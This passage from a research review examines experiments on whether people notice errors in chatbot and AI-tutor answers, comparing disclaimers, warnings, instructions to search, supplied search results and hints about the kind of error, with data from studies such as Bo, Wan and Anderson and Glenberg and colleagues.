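Researchers need to know which advice is right to tell whether a warning makes people more discerning or just more stubborn. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used two tasks with known answers: logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimating how many objects, such as chickpeas, were in a picture. The 400 participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. Half of the advice was good and half was bad.

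One group saw a disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the assistant might not know the full context. This is gentler than ChatGPT's notice because it doesn't mention mistakes. It was also hard to follow, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again about the advice.

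The table below includes only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as "good" if it would have improved that answer and "bad" otherwise. People can partly follow advice about a number, so the researchers measured reliance on the estimates in three ways. The last column shows the rate of reliance on good advice minus the rate for bad advice, much as discernment is hits minus false alarms.

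| Task and measure of reliance | Group | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: switched to the advised answer | No disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Estimates: moved towards the advice at all | No disclaimer | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| | Disclaimer | 91% | 78% | 13 points |
| Estimates: moved more than halfway | No disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
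| | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Estimates: adopted the advice almost entirely | No disclaimer | 47% | 32% | 15 points |
| | Disclaimer | 39% | 21% | 18 points |

On the reasoning questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less bad advice and, if anything, more good advice, so they were not simply resisting all advice. On the estimates, the disclaimer made people less willing to adopt advice almost unchanged, but the effect was nearly as large for good advice as for bad. The rate at which people adopted bad estimates this way fell from 32% to 21%, but reporting only that drop would have overstated the benefit.

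The difference between the tasks would make sense if a warning helps people only where they can judge the content. A reasoning question contains everything needed to answer it, so a wary reader can check the advice against the text. Nobody can count a heap of chickpeas from a photograph with much confidence, so being wary doesn't help a reader check an estimate. Bo, Wan and Anderson offer another explanation, that the advice on the estimates was longer and more detailed and may have put some people off reading it properly.

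The result may not need either explanation. On the reasoning questions, the ratio of good to bad reliance rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase. But the researchers made 12 such comparisons, covering three interventions and four measures of reliance, without adjusting for the number, and one positive result among 12 could easily be luck. The questions were also so hard that people got only 36% right on their own, when guessing would have given them 20%, so few can have been able to recognize bad advice. People with the disclaimer spent barely longer on the advice than people without it, so any extra checking must have been quick. No group's final answers were significantly better than those of the people who had seen plain advice.

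The disclaimer still compared well with two other designs. One group saw advice with the words the model was unsure of highlighted in red, and another had to work out the recommended answer from hints. On the reasoning questions, these groups followed bad advice 38% and 37% of the time, even less often than the disclaimer group. But they followed good advice 52% and 58% of the time, less often than people who saw plain advice. When people had to finish the arithmetic to see the advice on an estimate, the share who used good advice at all dropped from 91% to 67%. Some people apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort these designs required.

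Bo, Wan and Anderson doubt that a fixed disclaimer would stay useful, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Participants in their study typically finished in less than ten minutes, which may have been too little time for this to happen.

### A tutor that made mistakes

An earlier classroom study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), used naturally occurring AI errors instead of planted ones. Students in a Canadian university database course worked with a tutor built on GPT-4, then among the strongest models, on an assignment that earned bonus marks. Of the 199 students who completed it, about half had a tutor that ended its replies with a disclaimer such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

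The students first answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The help lowered their scores by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 for students whose tutor gave disclaimers and by 0.14 for the others, another difference just short of statistical significance. The students given disclaimers also changed slightly fewer parts of their answers, 1.04 on average against 1.26, but chance could easily explain that difference.

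Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the disclaimers made students rely less on misguided advice, but the students who lost fewer marks may instead have received better advice. Students with disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22, a significant difference. The researchers think the disclaimers may have led students to add more detail and more of their own thinking, and a fuller question can get a better reply. The researchers had also produced the disclaimers by changing the tutor's instructions, which could have altered the rest of its replies. Because every student sees a different text with a live chatbot, researchers cannot separate these explanations using scores alone.

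The study is still informative about people who already distrust AI. Before the assignment, students tended to disagree that chatbots' responses were accurate and reliable, giving an average rating of 3.15 out of 7. They still lost marks by taking bad advice, and grew more confident as they did so, although Kıyak and colleagues' reasoning implies that such sceptics should have been almost unaffected. Low trust in chatbots in general evidently didn't stop them from believing a particular reply. Because of the opening questionnaire, every student, with or without disclaimers, had also just been thinking about whether chatbots are reliable.

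Some students noticed errors. When asked afterwards whether the tutor had met their expectations, one wrote that it "confidently said things that were wrong and conflicted with the lecture slides". This student was doing an assignment, had the slides to compare with the tutor's answers, and brought up the errors in reply to a question that didn't mention them. This is about as close to spontaneous detection as anything in these experiments. The researchers did not count how many students in each group made such remarks about a particular error. That count would have tested the disclaimer more directly than the marks did.

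### A tutor that made none

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes an experiment with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving pairs of equations with a program in which a cartoon fox named Maddox gave hints and feedback. The researchers wrote all of his messages in advance and made sure they contained no errors.

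At the start of each of three solution methods, a pop-up told some pupils that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils' pop-up told them only to read his messages carefully. This is a better control than no message, because any pop-up might make pupils pay more attention. But the comparison can't separate the effect of telling pupils to expect mistakes from the effect of telling them to think critically.

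| Average per step of a problem | Told to read carefully | Told that Maddox can make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Pupils' own error rate | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Time spent (researchers' scale) | 1.36 | 1.60 |

Only the difference in hints was statistically significant. It shows that a warning can change what people do, which the medical trial did not find, but it does not measure detection. The error rate in the table covers the pupils' own algebra mistakes. Maddox made no mistakes for pupils to detect, so any suspicion of a particular hint would have been a false alarm. The researchers did not ask pupils whether they suspected any.

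It is not obvious why a child just told that the fox makes mistakes would ask it for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted further hints to clarify guidance they weren't sure about, or that the warning made them less sure of their own work. Seeking clarification would resemble asking a chatbot "Are you sure?". Pupils also sometimes click through hints to get the answer with less effort, which would look the same in the click log.

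A few pupils may also account for much of the average. The number of hints varied so widely among the warned pupils that some must have asked for far more than 1.09 per step and many for hardly any. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers could not tell whether the extra hints helped anyone learn.

### Less trust in AI, the same false belief

None of these experiments shows whether a warning keeps false content from influencing people's later thinking. Blanchard and colleagues describe one that does, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* by Spearing and colleagues (2025). Before people encountered AI-written misinformation, the researchers tried to lower their trust in AI as a source. People came to trust AI less in general, but the specific false content influenced their reasoning about as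 much as it did without the intervention.

The same thing happened to the database students, who distrusted chatbots but believed the tutor. A general opinion about a source can protect readers from a particular sentence only if they apply it to that sentence, and a smooth explanation gives them no cue to do so. For example, Ines can sincerely agree that AI is unreliable and still boil her pasta for too short a time.

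Discrediting a source is also a stronger measure than the usual one-line notice, because it gives people reasons to distrust AI. If discrediting AI lowers trust without reducing the influence of false content, a notice is unlikely to reduce that influence by lowering trust. A notice might still help in another way, such as by reminding readers at the right moment to check the content.

### Comparing the experiments

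| Experiment | Outcome | What the unwarned group had reason to think | Could people recognise an error? | Difference with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Accuracy ratings | Errors were likely, since they had to rate accuracy and most answers were flawed | Often, if they knew the subject | 6.5 to 9 points more fabrications detected |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Changes of diagnosis | ChatGPT disagreed with them | No, both diagnoses fitted | None detected |
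| Bo, Wan and Anderson, reasoning | Use of good and bad advice | The advice might be wrong when it contradicted their own answer | In principle, though the questions were hard | Less bad advice followed, and no less good advice |
| Bo, Wan and Anderson, estimates | Use of good and bad advice | The same | Hardly | Less wholesale adoption of both |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | Marks lost after using a tutor | Chatbots might be unreliable, since a questionnaire had just asked | Yes, with course materials | Smaller loss, not quite significant |
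| Nagashima and colleagues | Hints requested | They should read carefully | No, there were none | More hints |

The results suggest that a warning affects judgments more easily than decisions. Ratings of flawed answers fell, while sharing, diagnoses and the influence of false content hardly changed. This would fit the finding by Zheng and colleagues that people who only suspected a problem left the flawed paragraph alone about as often as those who noticed nothing.

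But whether people could recognise an error explains the pattern about as well. The two clearest signs of improvement, in the fabricated answers and the reasoning questions, come from tasks where a reader with enough knowledge or patience could have found the mistake. The warning brought no selective benefit where the advice was arguable or where checking it would have required counting chickpeas. Because the outcome and the chance of recognising an error changed together from one experiment to the next, it is not yet clear which mattered more.

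The experiments do not settle whether a warning helps more with blatant errors than with subtle ones. In the experiment on fabrications, detection rose by nine points for major fabrications and 6.5 for minor ones, but the relative increase was larger for the minor ones.

Every unwarned group in the table, except perhaps the pupils in Tokyo, already had some suspicion that AI could be wrong. More than half of Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants used chatbots at least weekly, and many must have seen ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes. A small effect therefore doesn't show how the first such warning affected people who had never considered that a chatbot could be wrong.

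### The verdict that general warnings are weak

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings are among the easiest interventions for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They base this mainly on the trial with medical students and the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. Their table of 18 studies does not include the studies of fabricated answers, database students or Maddox.

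"Mixed" is a fair summary of the evidence, and the three missing studies would have made it more mixed. "Weakest" is harder to defend, because the medical trial contained no AI errors and so cannot show that a warning fails to protect people from them. The review's table has an entry for how the researchers introduced the AI's error, but for this trial it describes only the notice. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues is better evidence, though the intervention that lowered trust was an attack on AI's credibility, which goes well beyond a notice.

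Ranking interventions also requires comparing them on the same task, as both studies of disclaimers did. In the classroom, Bo, Kumar and colleagues also showed some students the tutor's full instructions or a summary of its goals. Neither significantly affected students' marks, but the disclaimer's effect was close to significant. In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, the disclaimer was the only one of three interventions that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance, though on only one task. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless describe that experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This reading is odd because Bo, Wan and Anderson measured what people did with the advice and how confident they felt, but not whether the disclaimer had made them more aware of possible errors.

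Their practical advice doesn't depend on the ranking. They argue that organisations should not assume a notice will make users check answers, and that it may work better to tell people where an AI system tends to fail. Even in the most favourable experiment, where people only had to judge the answers, warned readers missed most of the minor fabrications.

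## Being asked to find errors or told where to look

Tom, whose only warning is "AI answers can contain mistakes", still has to decide whether to look for one and where. A researcher can make the first decision for him by giving him the task of finding errors, which is Omar's task, and can help with the second by telling him what usually goes wrong, as Ruth was told. Both instructions tend to improve detection, but people who know they are looking for errors can still miss most of them.

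### Children who could have noticed

Some of the earliest evidence comes from children. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave elementary school pupils essays that contradicted themselves. To invent an example, an essay might say that a cave fish has no eyes and, a few lines later, that it picks out its food by colour. Children noticed contradictions more often when the essay stated both halves outright than when they had to infer one of them. But even 12-year-olds accepted a sizeable share of the essays whose contradictions seemed obvious.

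The children could recall the statements when Markman asked about them, could draw the necessary inferences, and were not generally shy about questioning her. In further studies she had children repeat the sentences, so that they had both statements in mind at once, or warned them that there was a problem. She concluded that to notice the problem, a child has to store the two statements, draw any inference they need, hold the results in mind together and compare them. Children from third to sixth grade, roughly ages 8 to 12, could do all of this but did not do it spontaneously.

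If that is right, an instruction to search should help with steps a reader can take but hasn't. It can't help a reader who has forgotten the first statement by the time she reaches the second. *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm* (Winograd and Johnston, 1980) reports that Markman, in an earlier study, and Baker, in 1979, both saw detection improve when they explicitly told people to find the problem.

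In Winograd and Johnston's experiment, the detection rate rose as the questions became more pointed. They asked 20 sixth graders to act as consultants on whether stories by other sixth graders were easy to understand. Each child read four stories, each with one absurd sentence, such as a line about a dish falling off the dinner table in the middle of a visit to the circus. Children mentioned the absurd sentence in 41% of readings before being asked anything. They mentioned it in another 31% after up to four general questions, the last of which was "Did everything make sense?". In five of the remaining 22 readings, they identified it when asked "Are there any sentences that don't fit?". Because the children had been asked to judge the stories, the 41% is not a pure measure of spontaneous detection.

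A pointed question may make a child find an error, or it may only make her mention one she had already found. *Effects of Passage Type on Comprehension Monitoring and Recall* describes an experiment that separated these possibilities by measuring reading times. The times suggested that both good and poor sixth-grade readers had detected the inconsistencies, but the good readers were better at reporting them afterwards. So when an instruction to look for errors raises the number of reports, some of the increase may come from people who would have noticed the errors anyway but not mentioned them.

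One of Winograd and Johnston's four errors failed because some children could make sense of it. The story was set in a church and the odd sentence involved a teacher, so they assumed the teacher was at Sunday school. Readers can explain away a flaw in an AI explanation in the same way. A reader might accept the mistaken claim that pasta needs "fewer minutes" in the mountains by deciding that the whole meal, including the wait for the water, is over sooner. Telling her to look for errors would not necessarily help, because she has already looked at the sentence and found an explanation for it.

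### Adults who searched and felt they had understood

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave adults nearly every advantage in finding contradictions. The researchers told 94 psychology students that the texts could contain contradictions and asked them to search for any. They also pointed out and explained two contradictions in a practice text. In this report's terms, the students did a directed search with a specific forewarning. The students could take as long as they liked and reread freely, and each contradiction was between the last two sentences of the text.

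Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also varied whether the contradictory claim was presented as already known or as a new conclusion. One text, for example, described erratic changes in public opinion. In one version, the next sentence offered an explanation for "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it. In the other, the next sentence argued that confusion keeps citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

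| Text | Found the contradiction | Missed it but felt they had understood |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, contradiction refers back | 42 of 47 (89%) | 6% |
| One paragraph, contradiction is a new conclusion | 32 of 47 (68%) | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, contradiction refers back | 30 of 47 (64%) | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, contradiction is a new conclusion | 18 of 47 (38%) | 51% |

Glenberg and colleagues write in their discussion that students missed up to 51% of the contradictions, but that figure excludes students who missed a contradiction and said they understood the text poorly. In the hardest version, 62% of students missed the contradiction.

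The drop looks steeper once false alarms are counted. When the text was sound, students reported a contradiction in the last two sentences 15% of the time for single paragraphs and 19% for three paragraphs. Discernment was therefore 74 points in the easiest version and 19 in the hardest. The students and instructions were of the same kind throughout, so the difference comes from the text.

The researchers' explanation is that a reader tries to connect each new statement to something she has already read. When she reads "this stability", she looks back for the stability and finds erratic changes instead. She doesn't look back when she reads a new conclusion, because it follows from the first half of its own sentence. She adds it to what she knows and reads on. Extra paragraphs give her more places to connect a statement without noticing a clash.

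AI explanations contain many sentences in the harder form. "Because the water reaches the boil sooner, pasta needs fewer minutes" gives a reason and then draws a new conclusion from it. A reader who sees that the conclusion follows from the reason may never compare the sentence with the boiling point given two lines earlier. The experiment used only three topics, and no study covered here has repeated it with chatbot text, but the construction is common enough in explanations of any kind to be worth testing.

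Students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they had found the error. Across the four versions combined, students rated their understanding in the upper half of the scale in 80% of the cases where they found the contradiction and 68% of the cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, which resembles the presumption of honesty in truth-default theory. If so, asking Omar how well he understood the answer would reveal little about how well he had searched it for errors.

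The researchers had earlier run two unpublished experiments in which they did not ask anyone to search for errors. Students read 1,600 words about how we perceive size, and a late passage contradicted something they could have inferred from the earlier text. In one experiment, 92% of 24 students were fairly or very certain that they had understood the contradictory passage. In the other it was 95%, and in interviews afterwards none of them said they had noticed the contradiction. The difference between that zero and the 38% to 89% above may not be due only to the search, because the earlier contradiction was also much harder to see. Noticing it required an inference, whereas the contradictory statements in the later experiment were next to each other on the page.

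### A statistics tutor with a report button

The nearest equivalent with a chatbot is an experiment in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. Stevens, the university where Li works, describes the experiment in a press release, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they wanted to. Every reply had a button for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to report any issue they noticed and paid a small bonus to encourage reporting. Participants could also use an online textbook and search engines throughout.

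On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error.

The 15% figure doesn't match Ines's situation or Omar's. The bonus and the instruction to use the button made reporting part of the job, but the job was mostly to learn statistics, and a learner could do all the practice problems without reporting anything. So the figure is likely to be higher than the rate among people who have only a chatbot and a problem to solve, and lower than the rate among people whose whole task is to check its replies. Nobody has run those two comparisons with the same errors, so the size of either gap is a guess.

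This is a rate of reports, so some learners may have spotted an error without pressing the button. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for learners whose chatbot made none. Even if every correct answer in the first group came from someone who had noticed the error, fewer than one in three would have noticed it and benefited. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners were not assigned to groups purely at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap of 30 points or more.

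The learners' own accounts suggest why they used so little of the available help. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That is a sensible way for a statistician to save time, but beginners who know nothing about a topic won't notice any conflicts, so they never check. Others thought the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on topics new to them. People who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. Low trust may have made them look harder, but catching errors may also have lowered their trust.

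Less experienced chatbot users and people who were not native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Learners with less prior knowledge, and women, lost more marks on the practice problems when the chatbot was wrong. A study that recorded only reports would have shown which groups were more likely to miss errors, but not which were more harmed by them.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the chatbot instead of the instructions. Learners who used a version that gave shorter replies were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they made no more use of other resources. This fits Glenberg and colleagues' result well. Anyone who reads closely enough can find a fallacy in the text, and shorter replies left less text to read. But a false formula may look just as good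 in a short reply, and a learner who doesn't check the textbook won't find out that it is wrong.

The other version expressed uncertainty in every reply, which amounts to a constant general forewarning. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make such signals more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A chatbot that sounds equally unsure of everything doesn't help learners tell right answers from wrong ones. Learners who use it less in response avoid some errors but also miss some good explanations, so what they learn depends on what they do instead.

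### With the correct answer on the screen

The statistics learners could have looked things up but often didn't. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removed that choice. It follows up the experiment on fabricated answers described in the previous section, with newer models and 560 participants in the United States. Each participant rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were sound, three contained a minor fabrication and three a major one. As in the earlier experiment, asking for accuracy ratings directed participants to look for errors.

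One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Sound answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
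| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated sound answers only 0.32 points higher than answers with a minor fabrication. The gap grew to 0.62 points when people were given search results and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Unlike most of the warnings discussed so far, search results did not make people more suspicious of sound answers, and those who searched for themselves rated sound answers higher than the other two groups did.

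Nahar and colleagues checked whether the people who searched for themselves had found better pages, but in both groups about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer. The quality of the search results therefore doesn't explain why the groups treated the sound answers differently. The researchers suspect that people discount evidence in an AI system's favour when the system itself supplies it. People did not discount supplied evidence against the system.

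Minor fabrications received an average rating of about 3.4, which looks generous given that the correct answer was on the screen nine times out of ten. The rating may be partly deserved, because an answer with one invented detail is otherwise right, and someone who spotted the detail could reasonably give it a 3 or a 4. Someone who noticed nothing could give the same rating, so these figures don't show how many people caught the error. They do show that search helps less with small errors than with large ones. The gap between sound answers and major fabrications was 0.97 points without search results and 1.53 with people's own searches.

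People who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking correctly gave lower ratings to major fabrications, but not to minor ones. They were still more confident in all their ratings.

The experiment shows how useful a search is once someone has made it, but not how many people would make one, which is the main question in Ines's case. It also had an unwelcome result for companies that sell chatbots, because people who saw search results, from either source, thought less of the system afterwards than people who saw none.

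In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked participants to find errors in an AI system's step-by-step reasoning. Some read it as ordinary text, and others could move through it as a series of steps, a graph or a piece of code. People with the interactive displays detected more errors. Readers of Glenberg and colleagues' longer texts had too many other statements to connect a new one to, and a display that sets out one step at a time may prevent that problem. But everyone in this experiment had been asked to look for errors, and a reader who only wants the answer might skip the steps however well the interface lays them out.

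### Naming the kind of error

Readers who are told to look for errors must still work out what would count as one. *Children's ability to adjust their standards for evaluating comprehension* (1981) reports an experiment in which some children were told what kind of error to look for. The researchers played essays to 144 children aged 8 and 10 and asked them to say which ones had problems. Some essays contained false statements and others contradicted themselves. One group was told only that some essays had problems, a second that some statements would be false, and a third that some essays would be inconsistent. The second and third groups were also given examples.

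With the general instruction, children of both ages detected few of the problems. They detected more when the instructions named the kind of problem. The instructions also changed which kind was easier to find, so the children were not just trying harder. The examples showed them whether to check a sentence against what they might know about the world, which can reveal a falsehood, or against what they remembered of the rest of the essay, which can reveal a contradiction.

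A warning about one kind of error could therefore draw attention away from the others. The shift in difficulty is compatible with that, but it would also appear if the children got better at finding the kind they had heard about and stayed the same at finding the other. If warnings do draw attention away, Ruth may miss an invented temperature because she knows that the assistant confuses the directions of effects.

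Another possible explanation for Ruth's success is that her hint named the word "fewer", which occurs only once in the pasta text, so she could find the flawed sentence without knowing anything about cooking. More generally, suppose that one of ten sentences is wrong and a hint rules out eight of the correct ones. A reader who picks at random from the possible sentences will be right 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, without evaluating any of them.

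Giving away part of the answer is no fault in a warning whose purpose is to help people. It is a fault in an experiment that claims to measure whether readers have become better at judging explanations. Two additions would separate the effects:

- Some readers should get the hint with a sound text that contains the same feature, such as "At high altitude the air is thinner, so each breath takes in fewer oxygen molecules." If Ruth flags that sentence too, she is matching words.
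- Some should get the hint with a text that contains a different kind of error. If they find fewer of these than readers without a hint, the warning has narrowed their search and has not sharpened it.

Research on AI systems from before chatbots became common suggests that specific information can improve judgment as well as narrow the search. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases when spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them recognise the system's failures and by leading them to follow it more where it did well. A warning that listed only weaknesses would have given them no reason to follow it more. However, these people were accepting or overruling labels, which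 are right or wrong as a whole. A reader who hears that an assistant is weak on cooking at altitude knows which explanation to doubt but still has to find the wrong sentence in it.

A warning can also be about the input instead of the answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices using a statistical model. The model's price was badly off for a few apartments with an odd combination of rooms. People who could see how the model worked out its prices were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who saw only the price, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Pointing out the apartment's unusual features helped. That kind of message gives away less than Ruth's, because it tells people only that the model might fail in this case, and they still have to decide whether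 it has. A chatbot could similarly note that a question is unusual, if it could tell.

All of this assumes that somebody already knows where the system goes wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when nobody does. They trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a mark added to the picture or a blurred background, and then applied standard methods for explaining their decisions, one of which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result. A person who knows that the classifier may be relying on a mark in the corner can check whether the method highlights that corner. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the fault to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially when the signal was something like a blur, which has no particular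 place in the picture. Some methods also indicated a fault in classifiers that did not have it.

The explanations in that experiment were pictures and rankings rather than prose, and the fault was in the classifier, not the explanation, but the point about knowledge still applies. When participants know what sort of fault to expect, the test measures how well they can confirm a suspicion. Finding a fault that nobody has suspected is harder, and a developer who warns users about last year's typical errors prepares them only to check for those errors.

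### What stops a search

Looking for mistakes is part of a peer reviewer's job. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* three papers with methodological errors inserted. Each paper contained nine major errors, and reviewers reported fewer than three on average in the first paper. Training, whether face to face or self-taught, made little difference.

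Reviewers may have noticed flaws they didn't report. Their job is to advise an editor on whether to publish, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw doesn't need to list six more. The low count could have at least three causes, each requiring a different remedy.

*Missing knowledge* can keep a reviewer from recognising a flaw. An excellent cardiologist, for example, may not recognise a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. The statistics learners lacked knowledge almost by definition, so telling them to search for errors was of little use unless they also consulted the textbook. Access to the correct answer does not fully solve the problem, as the people with search results on their screens showed, because a reader must also notice small differences between a page and the AI's answer.

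Lack of time can't explain all failed searches, although reviewers usually fit the work in around other duties and learners who check the chatbot have less time for practice problems. Glenberg and colleagues' students worked at their own pace, needed no outside knowledge, and still missed between 11% and 62% of the contradictions. A few careless students didn't account for most of the misses, either. The numbers of students who fell for the illusion once, twice or never were close to those expected if everybody ran the same risk on each text.

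The remaining cause is stopping after the first find. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*, where spotting one abnormality on an image can make a doctor less likely to spot another. If the pasta text also gave a wrong boiling point, Omar might mark that, feel he had done his job, and miss the other error. The evidence on the reviewers is hard to interpret. Those who recommended rejecting a paper had reported more of its errors than those who did not, the opposite of what one would expect if rejection usually followed a single discovery. But finding many errors is itself a reason to reject, so some reviewers may still have stopped early.

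Most experiments on AI explanations plant a single error in each text, so they can't test whether readers stop looking after they find one. Glenberg and colleagues also used only one contradiction per text, so finding a real contradiction can't have made a student miss another. A student could still have stopped looking after a false alarm. Students given three paragraphs reported a contradiction in 30% of the texts that had none, most of which were unusual only in their length.

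Researchers could separate the three causes by keeping one subtle error fixed and varying the conditions. Suppose that 40% of searchers normally find it (the figures here are invented). If 60% find it after reading a page that states the relevant fact, without any hint that it matters, then lack of knowledge caused many of the misses. If doubling the time raises the rate to 45%, haste was a minor problem. If the rate falls to 25% when a blatant error comes earlier in the text, some people are stopping too soon, and the simplest remedy may be to tell them that there could be more than one error. The study would also need texts without errors, because people who expect a second error will sometimes find one that isn't there.

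## Which condition resembles real reliance on AI

The company behind Ines's assistant may want to know how many of its users would catch the mistake about the pasta. If they resembled the invented readers from the first section, a test would give 20% when nobody mentioned errors, 45% after a warning and 60% in a search. There is a simple argument for believing the lowest figure:

1. A test result carries over to a setting only if the causes of detection are alike in both.
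2. Ordinary users are pursuing another goal, and nobody tells them that the answer in front of them is flawed.
3. Spontaneous detection is therefore a better estimate of what they catch than detection after a warning or during a search.

Blanchard and colleagues observe that people who consult an organisation's chatbot are typically trying to complete a task rather than judge whether its claims are true, which supports part of the second premise. The argument works fairly well for people like Ines, but both premises need some revision.

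### Other causes of detection

Whether a reader detects a flaw depends on what the researcher says, but also on what the reader knows, how much she cares about the answer, how much time she has, whether she can look things up, and how often the assistant has been wrong before. An experiment can match real use in its instructions but differ in all these other factors. For example, nobody mentioned errors to the people who ranked survival items with a chatbot's help, but someone packing for a real desert crossing would have had more reason to doubt its list. The conclusion therefore holds only if the other factors are roughly the same in the experiment as in real use.

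Directed searches for errors differ from ordinary use of AI, but they can still give a rough ceiling on what ordinary users will catch, provided that the searchers have at least the same knowledge and sources. Someone reading an explanation while planning dinner is unlikely to notice an error that a forewarned reader couldn't find with unlimited time. Studies that forbid web searches don't provide this ceiling, because a real user could look up what the participants could not.

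The second premise, that nobody tells users a particular answer is flawed, fits a general forewarning as well as it fits spontaneous detection. Nobody tells Ines or Tom that this answer is flawed, and Tom has read only that AI answers can contain mistakes. To favour spontaneous detection alone, the premise would have to be that nobody has told users that answers *may* be flawed, which is false for a great many users because chatbots display notices telling them so.

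In practice the difference may be small. Standing notices have weak effects even in experiments. A regular user may well have learned to ignore the notice, so although she has been given a general warning, she probably reads much as if she hadn't.

A researcher who wants to measure the effect of a warning should remove the usual notice from her unwarned group, as described earlier, but one who wants to know what users catch should leave it in, because users see it too. Answering both questions requires a separate unwarned group for each.

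Real users also hear a lot of reassurance. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also markets its system, and that promoting an AI tool as reliable or already vetted may suppress the doubt the disclaimer is meant to raise. A test that includes the company's disclaimer but not its advertising could overestimate how suspicious customers are.

### What people say they check

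A critic might reply that users don't need to be warned. Most people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already expected mistakes from generative AI, and only 2% said it never makes any. Of the 890 people who gave a valid answer to an open question about whether they check its results, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. If that is how people use AI, Omar may represent them better than Ines does.

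But just before the question about checking, these people had answered questions about how often AI makes mistakes, and then how often it gets facts wrong, makes things up or contradicts experts. Someone who has just agreed that chatbots make things up may find it awkward to say that she never checks. The survey thus has the same weakness as an experiment that asks about errors too early.

Records of behaviour don't have that weakness. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results, and nearly nine in ten of those summaries cited at least three sources. On pages with a summary, people clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without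 a summary.

These figures show how rarely people opened the evidence, but not how often they doubted the summary. Someone who distrusts a summary can ignore it, search again or go straight to a site they know. The drop from 15% to 8% also can't be attributed entirely to the summaries, because they appear more often for searches phrased as questions. Someone asking when a shop closes may not need to open a link, whether or not AI wrote the answer.

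Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to conversations like Ines's. The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned the reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out possible missing context in 20.3%. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who ask one question and leave after reading the reply, without writing down any doubts they may have.

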